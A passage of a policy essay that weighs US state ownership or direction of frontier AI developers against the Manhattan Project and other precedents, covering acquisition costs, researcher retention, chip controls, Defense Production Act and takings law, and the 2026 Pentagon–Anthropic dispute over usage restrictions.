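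Not all of this money goes into frontier AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, much of the computing serves ordinary business customers, and some of the data centres are in other countries. But the total leaves out SpaceX, which also develops AI. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027.

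A government that wanted to own the developers would also have to buy them. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, or $1.1 trillion without them. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the price was $97.17 by the end of the next day. Buying every share at that price would have cost around $1.75 trillion.

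| | Amount | Share of a year's US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, whole cost in today's money | About $40 billion | 0.1% |
| Manhattan Project, peak year at the same share of today's economy | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Planned 2026 investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |
| US defence budget, per year | About $1 trillion | 3.3% |
| Anthropic, at its offer price | $1.5 trillion | 4.9% |
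| SpaceX, at its stock-market listing in June 2026 | $1.77 trillion | 5.8% |

Anthropic alone would therefore cost about one and a half times the annual defence budget. OpenAI has no market price yet, but if it were worth as much as Anthropic, buying both companies and SpaceX would cost $4.8 trillion, nearly five years of defence spending. That purchase would include SpaceX's rocket business but not Google's AI models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $500 billion in value in one day at the end of October, a fall of 13 percent according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), which implies that it was still worth about $3.3 trillion. Adding Alphabet would bring the total to about $8 trillion, more than a quarter of a year's national output.

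The government would also take on the companies' spending commitments. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic had committed more than $450 billion to buying and leasing computing capacity by 2030, and another $450 billion by 2045. A public owner would get that capacity but would have to keep paying for it even if demand for AI fell. Other developers also lose money. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and reports that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

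A purchase would cost less than these figures suggest, because a government that paid $1.5 trillion for Anthropic would own a company worth about that much. Taxpayers would bear the interest on the money it borrowed and any fall in the company's value, which could be large. If the company lost a third of its value because researchers left or foreign customers no longer trusted it, taxpayers would lose $500 billion, about four times what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost at today's scale.

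The government could also buy less than the whole company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic worth about $308 billion at the offer price. A government that wanted only control would not need to buy those shares. It could buy shares that carry a majority of the votes. If it wanted only a veto over a few decisions, a golden share might be enough.

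Finally, the price of buying the developers could fall. Schneier and Sanders propose nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors turn against them, and investors were already nervous in the autumn of 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their spending at the end of October. A crash would make the developers much cheaper, but it would also suggest that AI was less valuable than its makers had claimed, which would weaken the reason for buying them.

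Private companies can also raise money on a scale that once required a government. Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks managing its share sale had used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Anthropic also planned to raise $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Together, these come to almost $120 billion raised within a week, nearly all of it for the company itself. The Manhattan Project's peak year would cost roughly the same today.

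This weakens, but does not remove, an old argument for state projects, that only a government can pay for something so large. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, and they may not be able to keep doing so. A government could keep funding AI through a financial panic, but that might be a mistake, because investors sometimes stop paying for something because it isn't worth the money.

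A government could instead build its own computing and leave the companies alone. Epoch AI estimates that spending $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of economic output that NASA received at the height of the Apollo programme, would allow a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. That is more than 5,000 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest about three times that annual sum in 2026, so even a project on the scale of Apollo would struggle to outspend the private sector. To get ahead, the government would probably have to use the companies' chips.

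### The people who do the work

If a government bought an AI developer, the company's best researchers could resign and join a competitor or start one if they disliked the new owner. A group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 because they were concerned that it was not developing AI safely, and they founded Anthropic. Five years later, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion.

Money would be one reason to leave. Most federal civil servants have salaries capped at about $200,000 a year, while each of Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth around $20 billion at the offer price. Founders are an extreme case, but ordinary researchers at the leading companies can also earn many times a government salary.

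This does not worry Schneier and Sanders. They would bring pay at a nationalized OpenAI or Anthropic into line with the civil service and let anyone who objects "go elsewhere". In return, staff would get a chance to develop AI safely in the public interest, which many of them say is why they joined. Some would probably accept, but the people a project most needs are not always those who care least about money. A public AI company that lost half of its best researchers to Google might be unable to catch up.

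In Hart and colleagues' model, an employee whom nobody can replace has the same incentive to innovate as a private owner, because he can bargain for half of what his ideas are worth. A few AI researchers may be nearly irreplaceable. A state-owned developer could therefore innovate about as well as a private one if it could pay them what they bargained for. A fixed pay scale would prevent this bargaining and leave them with much weaker incentives.

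The wartime government got around this problem by leaving most pay to its contractors, although few physicists then had a well-paid private alternative. The American nuclear weapons laboratories still work in much the same way. A state AI project could pay market salaries through a contractor, but this would save little money, and voters might object to someone who was effectively a public employee earning $10 million a year.

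Security clearances are a more serious obstacle. The government normally grants them only to US citizens, and the checks for the highest level can take many months. *America's Superintelligence Project* says a large fraction of the frontier researchers in American companies are Chinese nationals, though it gives no count. It treats them as a security problem because the Chinese government is known to pressure people through their families and finances. A project that excluded them might be safer from spies but would lose much of its talent, and some of the excluded researchers might go home and work for Chinese developers.

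The 1940s offer some support for employing foreign researchers despite the security risk. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team's reactor first ran in December 1942, a year after Italy and the United States went to war. Without him and other foreign-born scientists, the Americans would probably have needed longer to build the bomb. The spy Nunn May came from Britain, one of America's closest allies, so nationality was a poor guide to loyalty. A modern project could vet foreign researchers one by one, as the army did, but some would fail the checks and others would refuse to take them.

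People are also less likely to leave in an emergency. Fear of a German bomb led many scientists to put up with censorship and a remote site in the desert. If AI researchers came to believe their country was in similar danger, many might accept lower pay and stricter rules. Until then, a government that took over a developer would be asking them to make such sacrifices without the fear that motivated the wartime scientists.

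### Directing the work without buying the companies

Some people who oppose a Manhattan Project for AI still want the state to do a great deal. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that Congress should model any national AGI programme on Apollo. Chessen is a former diplomat who works at RAND, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.

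They think a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, and they cite nuclear power as a warning. They say it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet lost public support partly because people associated it with the bomb. This is plausible, although cost and liability also held nuclear power back.

Chessen and Martell also fear that such a project would encourage a race that the United States might lose. China plans to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and they say it is expanding its electricity supply five times as fast as the United States. They expect the country that makes the best use of AI throughout its economy to benefit most, whoever invents it first. They therefore want the government to teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for safety research and for technical approaches that companies neglect. They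 also want it to expand the electricity supply and negotiate with China to prevent a dangerous escalation.

Chessen and Martell therefore offer little support to anyone who wants to leave AI to the market. Apollo was itself a state project. NASA set the goal, chose the contractors and paid them, and by Chessen and Martell's own figures the programme took about as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project. They reject secrecy, military control and concentration on a single use.

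The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* similarly argues that private companies did much of the work in both historical projects, but the government planned, scheduled and coordinated it and seldom bought anything ready-made. Nobody does this for AGI today. Operation Warp Speed was the government's 2020 effort to speed up Covid vaccine development. The government paid drug companies in advance and left them in private hands.

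Direction of this kind would avoid the purchase price and most of the disruption to staff. The government could pay for safety research, reserve computing power for work it considers urgent, and make good security a condition of its contracts. But a company that earns most of its money from other customers can turn down a contract whose terms it dislikes. The Manhattan Project's main contractors had far less reason to do so. The government would need a law to stop a training run against the company's wishes, and officials who understood the work well enough to use that law. Cowen's doubts about the state's abilities therefore apply to regulation too, but less strongly, because a regulator needs far fewer specialists than a developer and does not have to invent anything.

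## Whether AI can be owned by a state in the way that fissile material was

A government that wanted to own advanced AI would first have to decide what to own. In 1946 this was easy for Congress, because whoever controlled fissile material controlled the bomb. AI may have no equivalent material. What a government could own depends largely on whether AI is more like a bomb, a single product with a rare ingredient, or more like electricity, which people use for almost everything.

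Around 2019, Martin and Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the bomb came out of very unusual circumstances. By 1942 physicists already understood the principles of fission, and the hard but narrow problem that remained was packing enough of the right kind of atom into a small enough space. Refugees from Europe had brought many of the world's best physicists to the United States, and the war supplied money and urgency. Martin and Halina thought AI had none of these conditions behind it and compared it to the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and which needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

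Parts of this comparison are out of date. The paper said the world might take several decades to spend as much on AI as the Manhattan Project cost, but four technology companies now invest that much about every 20 days, though not all of it goes into AI. AI research also looks narrower than it did, since developers found that training larger models on more data and more chips usually makes them better. But AI still has no equivalent of the first nuclear test in July 1945, which showed that the bomb worked, because people disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence.

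### Six features compared

| | Nuclear technology in 1946 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Visibility of production | Vast plants and radioactive material | Large data centres, though smaller sites are easy to hide |
| Civilian uses | Few, mainly research and medicine | Almost any work that involves a computer |
| Who holds the knowledge | Government scientists and contractors | Staff of rival companies, with much of the basic science public |
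| Cost of another copy | A fresh supply of fissile material for each bomb | Almost nothing |
| Who was there first | The government | Companies, after decades of state-funded research |

The two technologies are most alike in needing a scarce physical input and least alike in the cost of copying.

Frontier AI is fairly visible during training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) cites an estimate that in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres of the largest class, those with a power supply above 100 megawatts. Satellites can spot buildings of that size, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing, and most data centres also handle ordinary computing. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than uranium because they give off no radiation.

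The enrichment level of uranium separates most civilian uses from military ones. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor contains about 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and bomb makers want about 90 percent. Congress could therefore let companies own reactor fuel and still keep the bombs for the state. No measurement can sort AI models this way. A model that is good at finding faults in software is useful both to a bank's security team and to someone trying to steal from the bank.

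In 1946 most people who knew how to build a bomb had worked for the government or its contractors. AI researchers work for competing companies, and for years they published many of their methods. In a free country the state cannot own these researchers, and no state can measure their talent as easily as it can count chips.

### Why owning the material meant owning the bomb

Nobody has found a way to make a nuclear bomb without fissile material, and each bomb needs its own supply. Knowing how a bomb works does not replace that material, and Sastry and colleagues cite historical case studies in which countries with access to weapon designs often could not build a weapon.

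Theft shows the difference most clearly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. A thief who took that much could make one bomb and would leave the owner with 25 kilograms less, while copying a bomb's drawings would not give the thief a bomb.

### Chips as the new uranium

Advanced chips are the best candidate for an AI equivalent of fissile material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" and notes that both require long and difficult production processes. Computing power largely determines a model's capability, much as the amount of fissile material affects the size of an explosion. Chips are also physical objects, so a government can locate them and stop smuggling.

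Sastry and colleagues make this case more carefully. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide, easy to count, and easy to withhold, because whoever has the chips can disconnect an unwelcome user. They also come from very few suppliers. In 2020 TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips that contract manufacturers produced, and it depended on machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, knew how to build. Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the graphics chips for data centres. By comparison, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Judged by the number of suppliers, chips would be easier for a government to control than nuclear equipment.

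A law on AI chips could also exempt ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres were only about 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

Much of this supply is outside the United States, but that was also true of uranium. Most of the Manhattan Project's ore came from a mine in the Belgian Congo, and the American and British governments secured it by contract without owning the mine.

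The US government has owned a scarce input before without running the companies that used it. From 1954 to 1964 it owned all reactor fuel and leased it to electricity companies. Congress could in principle take ownership of every advanced chip in the country and lease the chips back to developers, who would lose them if they broke the rules. The government would have to pay for the existing chips and then keep buying new ones, because an AI chip is out of date within a few years, whereas uranium-235 that Oak Ridge produced in 1945 would still work today.

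The comparison of chips to uranium has a flaw, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The counterpart of the enriched uranium is the trained model. To own AI as the Atomic Energy Commission owned uranium, a state would therefore have to own the model's weights, which are much harder to keep.

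### Copied weights and cheaper training

A thief can copy a model's weights without the owner noticing, because the original weights stay in place. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with moderate technical skill can use the model without paying for its training. Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel to this.

Controlling chips still has some value after a model has been copied, because the copy needs chips to run. A single copy needs few, but a government that wanted a million copies to do research or run cyberattacks would need a great many. Chip controls could therefore limit a rival state even after its spies had stolen a model. They would do much less to stop a small group that needed only one copy to get a recipe for a virus.

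Training a model to a given level of ability also takes fewer chips over time. If a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms and chips cut that number by two-thirds each year, about 3,700 chips would be enough after three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a state could probably hide 5,000 chips if it already had them.

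Even now, 5,000 high-end chips running at 30 percent of full speed, the rate Sastry and colleagues assume in a similar calculation, would reach the threshold in Biden's 2023 order in just over two years. A state could go faster by linking several hidden sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also reports that the computing a chip does per unit of electricity grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After five years the same power supply could support about ten times as much computing, so a given amount of computing would attract far less attention. For this reason the paper recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of looking for data centres. Barnett and Scher add that other countries could eventually make their own advanced chips, which would remove the advantage of having so few suppliers.

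Uranium enrichment plants have also become easier to hide. Modern centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime plants consumed, and Iran built a plant inside a mountain. But physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, and nobody knows of a similar limit for dangerous AI. Sastry and colleagues conclude that control over computing may mainly affect when people get a given ability, rather than whether they get it. Delay could still be very useful if governments used the time to prepare defences.

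Grogan goes much further, arguing that open models have already caught up with private ones for most purposes and that an expensive training run no longer protects a company from competitors. His main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported a training cost of under $6 million for a model that he says matched one of OpenAI's best at reasoning. That figure is misleading because it leaves out earlier experiments and the price of the chips. Investors also don't seem to believe him. Anthropic was worth $380 billion when he wrote in March 2026 and about four times as much in November. If he were right, though, a state that bought the leading developers would be paying for capabilities it could get by downloading open models.

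### Strategic technologies that stayed mostly private

The July 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner treats nuclear weapons as the exception, noting that electricity and steel stayed largely private. For most weapons, governments buy general inputs like these from private industry and keep only the last steps of production secret. If AI is also a general input that becomes a weapon only after much further work, the state can protect that work and leave the rest alone. This was a reasonable description in 2024. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of a set of real programming problems, while another company's product built around a model solved 14 to 23 percent. Developers have since trained their models to use tools and finish long tasks without such help. The reply's advice to protect only the last steps looks weaker now that more of the useful ability is in the weights.

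Its history also relies a little too much on the United States. Private companies built most of the US electricity supply and still own most of it, but France nationalised its electricity industry in 1946, and Britain took over more than 500 suppliers in 1948. Electricity has about as many uses as any technology, and both governments owned the supply for decades without running the factories that used it. A state can therefore own a technology with many uses, though the breadth of use may make ownership unattractive.

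The American government has had a great deal of influence over other technologies without a lasting monopoly on them, and its involvement has taken several forms. In aviation, private inventors came first, the army became a customer in 1909, and federal licensing followed in 1926. In telecommunications, the government took over the telephone network in 1918 as a wartime measure, handed it back a year later, and then regulated AT&T as a private near-monopoly until the company's break-up in 1984. In computing, the armed forces paid for early machines and bought most of the first integrated circuits, but business customers soon mattered more.

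Leung's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, looks for a pattern in such cases. It covers what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and serious consequences for national security. She rated seven candidates and studied the three that scored highest overall, which were aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She left out nuclear technology because it scored low on generality, though it scored high on economic value and security. These ratings are matters of judgement. She rated microprocessors low on security, for example, and three years later the US government was restricting exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds.

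In Leung's three cases, the state paid for much of the early research, and companies gradually took over both the spending and the innovation. The state then came to depend on the companies for technology and, as it grew more worried about security, tried harder to stop them from selling that technology abroad. Aerospace fits this pattern least well, because the state remained the industry's most important customer. When she wrote, even SpaceX depended on government contracts, although it has since built a large business selling internet access to the public.

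From this, Leung predicted that governments would tighten their control over AI companies, especially through export rules, but she did not predict state ownership. She also expected the industry to split between companies willing to sell to the military and companies that refused. The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI and its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 roughly fit this prediction, although Anthropic had not refused all military work.

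### How the United States lost control of cryptography

Until the 1970s, most serious American work on codes took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. University researchers then began to publish their own work, and in 1977 three of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a method that lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The government tried and failed to restrict access to it.

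Leung describes many attempts by the NSA to keep control of encryption. The agency asked researchers to submit papers before publication, privately pressed some to withdraw them, used a secrecy law to seize patents, and lobbied for weaker standards. The official standard of 1977 had a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found the right one in less than three days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a programmer could make a code enormously stronger by choosing a method with a longer key, without needing a factory or rare material.

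Export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, would have had to register as an arms dealer to publish his encryption program online. He sued, and his case helped loosen the rules. Software companies were meanwhile losing foreign sales to competitors who faced no such restrictions. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its controls.

The government could no longer prevent people from using strong encryption, but it could sometimes pay to get around it. Leung cites a Reuters report that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a weak component the default in its products. Companies that rarely dealt with the public were also much more willing to cooperate with the government than famous ones such as Apple.

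An AI model, like an encryption program, is a file, and a state that cannot stop encryption programs from spreading will struggle to stop AI models. But unlike inventing a code, which a mathematician can do with a pencil, training a frontier model requires a large amount of computing hardware. The state can therefore control who trains a model by controlling the hardware, but this does not stop a finished model from being copied.

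### What researchers still get from the nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The works note several differences between the two, including that AI is software, that it changes very quickly, that private industry dominates it, that compliance with any agreement would be hard to check, and that there is no shared alarm about AI like the alarm that followed Hiroshima.

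Hatz nevertheless concludes that the comparison is useful, because most of its uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rival states might behave. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the idea of mutual assured destruction to a world in which states can sabotage each other's AI projects. The comparison also provides warnings, and several authors take the failure of the Baruch Plan as evidence that rivals will reject any agreement that locks in one country's lead. Finally, it makes drastic proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work.

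This defence is modest, and Hatz's selection of works weakens it further. She included only works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so writers who thought there was nothing to learn were unlikely to appear. Her review supports using nuclear history as a source of ideas and warnings, but it gives no reason to expect that a policy that worked for uranium will work for AI. Many of the writers she covers doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency could simply copy the original.

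### Technology and timing

Private industry's dominance of AI, which Hatz lists among the differences, is partly a result of timing. The government had no nuclear industry to displace in 1946, whereas AI companies were well established before most officials took notice.

Yet the US government was involved in AI long before these companies existed. According to Leung, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s, with few conditions in the early years. In 1983 it announced a ten-year, $1 billion programme to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like people. The results disappointed, and by the end of the decade DARPA had made severe cuts. Officials made no attempt to own the field, presumably because it had produced so little of value. When neural networks began to work well, around 2012, companies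 were ready to pay for them.

Being first would not necessarily have given the state lasting control. It was first in both aerospace and cryptography but kept far more control over aerospace. Rockets are large, expensive and hard to build in secret, while an encryption method may fit on a few pages. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, worked out essentially the same method as RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, but the researchers in Massachusetts discovered it independently four years later. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that state control depends more on the nature of a technology than on who discovers it.

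A state can also take ownership of an industry that is already established. Britain's electricity suppliers had been in business for decades when Parliament nationalized them. Taking over an established industry is more expensive and meets more opposition, but a determined government can still do it.

Timing therefore probably explains much of why the US government does not own the data centres. If the Pentagon had built the first ones for a secret weapon, Congress might well have kept them, as it kept Oak Ridge. But because of the technology, owning them would achieve less than owning nuclear facilities did. A government could own every large data centre in the country and still not control models whose weights were already public. It would also have come under pressure to share the technology with private companies. Congress gave up the government's monopoly on reactors after eight years,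 before private companies had sold any nuclear electricity, whereas a state monopoly on AI would have had a commercial product as soon as its models could write a useful program.

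## What United States law lets a government take or command

Congress could pass an AI version of the 1946 Act, but a president who did not want to wait would have to use existing laws. The strongest of these is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 to supply the Korean War.

### The Defense Production Act, power by power

The original DPA let the president requisition private property needed for national defence. Congress let this power lapse in 1953 and has not revived it, so the DPA no longer lets a president take over a company or its equipment. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them.

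Officials mostly use the Act for priority orders, which a company must accept and fill ahead of other work if the president considers them necessary for national defence. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 such orders a year, mostly for routine supplies. It could use them to get Nvidia's chips or computing time in Amazon's data centres before other customers. The company still gets paid. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is trivial for a trillion-dollar company, but a judge can also order the company to comply.

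Allocation is a broader power, which lets the president direct materials, services and facilities to the uses he chooses. He could in principle reserve advanced chips for approved projects and leave other developers without any. To control the general civilian market for a material, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious hardship for civilian buyers. Advanced chips are scarce, but the rest of that finding would be hard to justify because the armed forces use only a small share of them. It would be even harder to justify if the aim was to stop dangerous training rather than to supply the military. There is little precedent either way, because presidents barely used allocation between the early Cold War and 2020, when the government used it to keep masks and gloves in the country.

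The Act also lets the government demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Biden's 2023 order used this power to require reports on large training runs, and another president could restore that requirement without asking Congress. Officials could use this power to learn about a training run but not to forbid one.

Two milder powers could also matter for AI. The government can lend money or promise to buy goods in order to expand production of something it needs. It can also sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and protect the participants from antitrust suits, which might help developers who wanted to pause training jointly but feared a court would treat their agreement as a cartel.

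### Model weights and terms of use

No court has decided whether a priority order can cover a model's weights. The DPA applies to "materials", which it defines broadly enough to include products and some technical information, so a government lawyer could argue that weights qualify. The developer could reply that it sells access to the model, not the weights themselves, and under the Commerce Department's regulations a supplier may reject a priority order for something it does not supply.

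The same regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. A usage policy that every customer must accept looks like a regular term. The government could answer that Commerce can rewrite its regulations, and that the Act lets the president attach conditions when he allocates services.

A judge might well want clearer instructions from Congress before accepting that. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the courts to apply the major questions doctrine to AI. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. They are writing about licensing rules, but the argument applies equally to a 1950 supply law.

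Much would depend on what the government asked for. It could probably require the company to prioritize its order for a model the company already sells, on the usual terms. Its authority to demand the same model without those terms would be more doubtful. Its authority to demand a new model, trained so that it no longer refuses certain requests, would be the most doubtful, because the company would have to make something it had never offered. The DPA also excludes employment contracts from priority orders, so the government could not use it to make a researcher stay and do the work.

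### Youngstown and the steel mills

On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and steelworkers were due to strike within hours. They wanted higher pay, and the companies would not agree unless the government let them raise prices. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running their mills, but as managers for the United States.

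The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman on 2 June. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court said that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution itself, and that Truman's rested on neither. Two statutes allowed the government to seize property, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met their conditions. They considered one of them, the DPA's requisition clause, too slow for the emergency. In 1947 Congress had considered a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Black also rejected the argument that commanding the armed forces gave Truman authority over factories at home.

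Courts now rely at least as much on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who seized OpenAI by executive order would have a weaker legal case than Truman had, because Congress has since let the requisition clause lapse.

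The other statute, the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. The act might apply to a purely military model, if a court accepted that a model was an article and a data centre was a plant. It would be much harder to apply to a commercial product like Claude.

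Presidents have had more success when Congress acted first. In 1916 Congress authorised the wartime takeover of transport systems, and Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways at the end of 1917. A 1943 law let Franklin Roosevelt seize plants and mines to prevent strikes from interrupting war production. But courts disagreed about what the law covered. When the army took over parts of Montgomery Ward, a retail chain, in December 1944, a district judge ruled that selling goods did not count as production. An appeals court reversed that ruling, and the army returned the business before the Supreme Court could rule.

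### Paying for what is taken

The government must pay even for a seizure that Congress has authorised. The Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use without just compensation, which normally means the market price. In 1918 Congress promised the railway owners payments based on their average income over the previous three years.

When the government takes over a business, it can owe the owners for lost customers as well as for the use of the building and machines. The Supreme Court held this in 1949, in a case about an Omaha laundry that the army took over in 1942 and kept until after the war. By the same reasoning, a government that took over Anthropic for two years might have to pay for every customer who had moved to a competitor.

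Copying the weights might also count as a taking, even though Anthropic would still have the original. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. But a company has no such claim if it submits data in return for permission to sell its product, knowing that the government may disclose the data. Congress might therefore get access to weights without paying compensation by making access a condition of a licence.

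The government usually owes no compensation when it only forbids something. In 1942 it ordered most gold mines to close, to free workers and machinery for metals that the war effort needed more. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the order was not a taking because the government had never taken possession of the mines. If courts treated AI the same way, Congress could ban the largest training runs without paying the developers.

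Ackerman's demand that the owners receive nothing would therefore almost certainly fail in court if the government took their shares outright. Sanders has a better legal argument, because he calls his transfer of shares a tax, and Congress has wide power to tax. But no court has ruled on a tax that takes half of a company's stock, and the companies would surely argue that it is a taking.

The law therefore explains well why no president has seized an AI company, but it does little to explain why Congress has not acted. Congress can authorise and pay for a seizure, or regulate strictly at lower cost, and no constitutional rule prevents it from doing either.

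### Whether AI research could be born secret

The main test of the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons information came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. The government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop publication, and he did, reasoning that people must be alive to benefit from free speech. A newspaper then printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has decided whether the rule is constitutional.

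An AI version would need a new law, and that law would be subject to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher think courts would treat secrecy for AI research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. Courts nearly always reject these bans. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. To justify such a ban, the government has to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

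The judge in the 1979 hydrogen bomb case knew what the weapon could do, but the effects of a paper on a more efficient training method are harder to predict. The paper might contribute to a dangerous model some years later, or to a better medical tool. Mark and Scher say that no precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risk, even a risk to humanity's survival. Enforcement would also be awkward, because a public trial over a secret can reveal more of it.

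They think a licensing scheme would have better prospects, partly because a model's weights may not count as speech. Training algorithms are text that engineers write and discuss, so they resemble the encryption program that Daniel Bernstein won the right to publish. Weights only instruct a machine, and nobody reads them to learn what another person thinks. The appeals court in Bernstein's case did not extend protection to the machine-readable form of his program, but its ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

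Even if weights count as speech, Congress could probably require a licence to release them. The scheme would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A rule based only on a model's capabilities, not on the content of its output, would be fairly easy to defend. A rule against models that give instructions for making a biological weapon would be harder to defend because it concerns the content of the answers, so the government would have to show that its reasons were compelling and that the rule was no broader than necessary.

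Mark and Scher think it could do so. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a human rights group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Their conclusion is plausible, but they favour tight restrictions on AI, and a judge less worried about AI might see little resemblance between helping a terrorist group and publishing software.

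Congress could therefore probably control the release of finished AI models more easily than the research behind them, whereas it controlled both nuclear weapons and the research behind those.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The Trump administration tested several of these limits in its dispute with Anthropic. Most of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

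American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department allowed many uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control.

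In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI made it possible to learn so much about so many people.

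The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who should decide. Hegseth would not let a supplier veto a lawful military operation, and Amodei did not trust existing law to prevent the uses that worried him.

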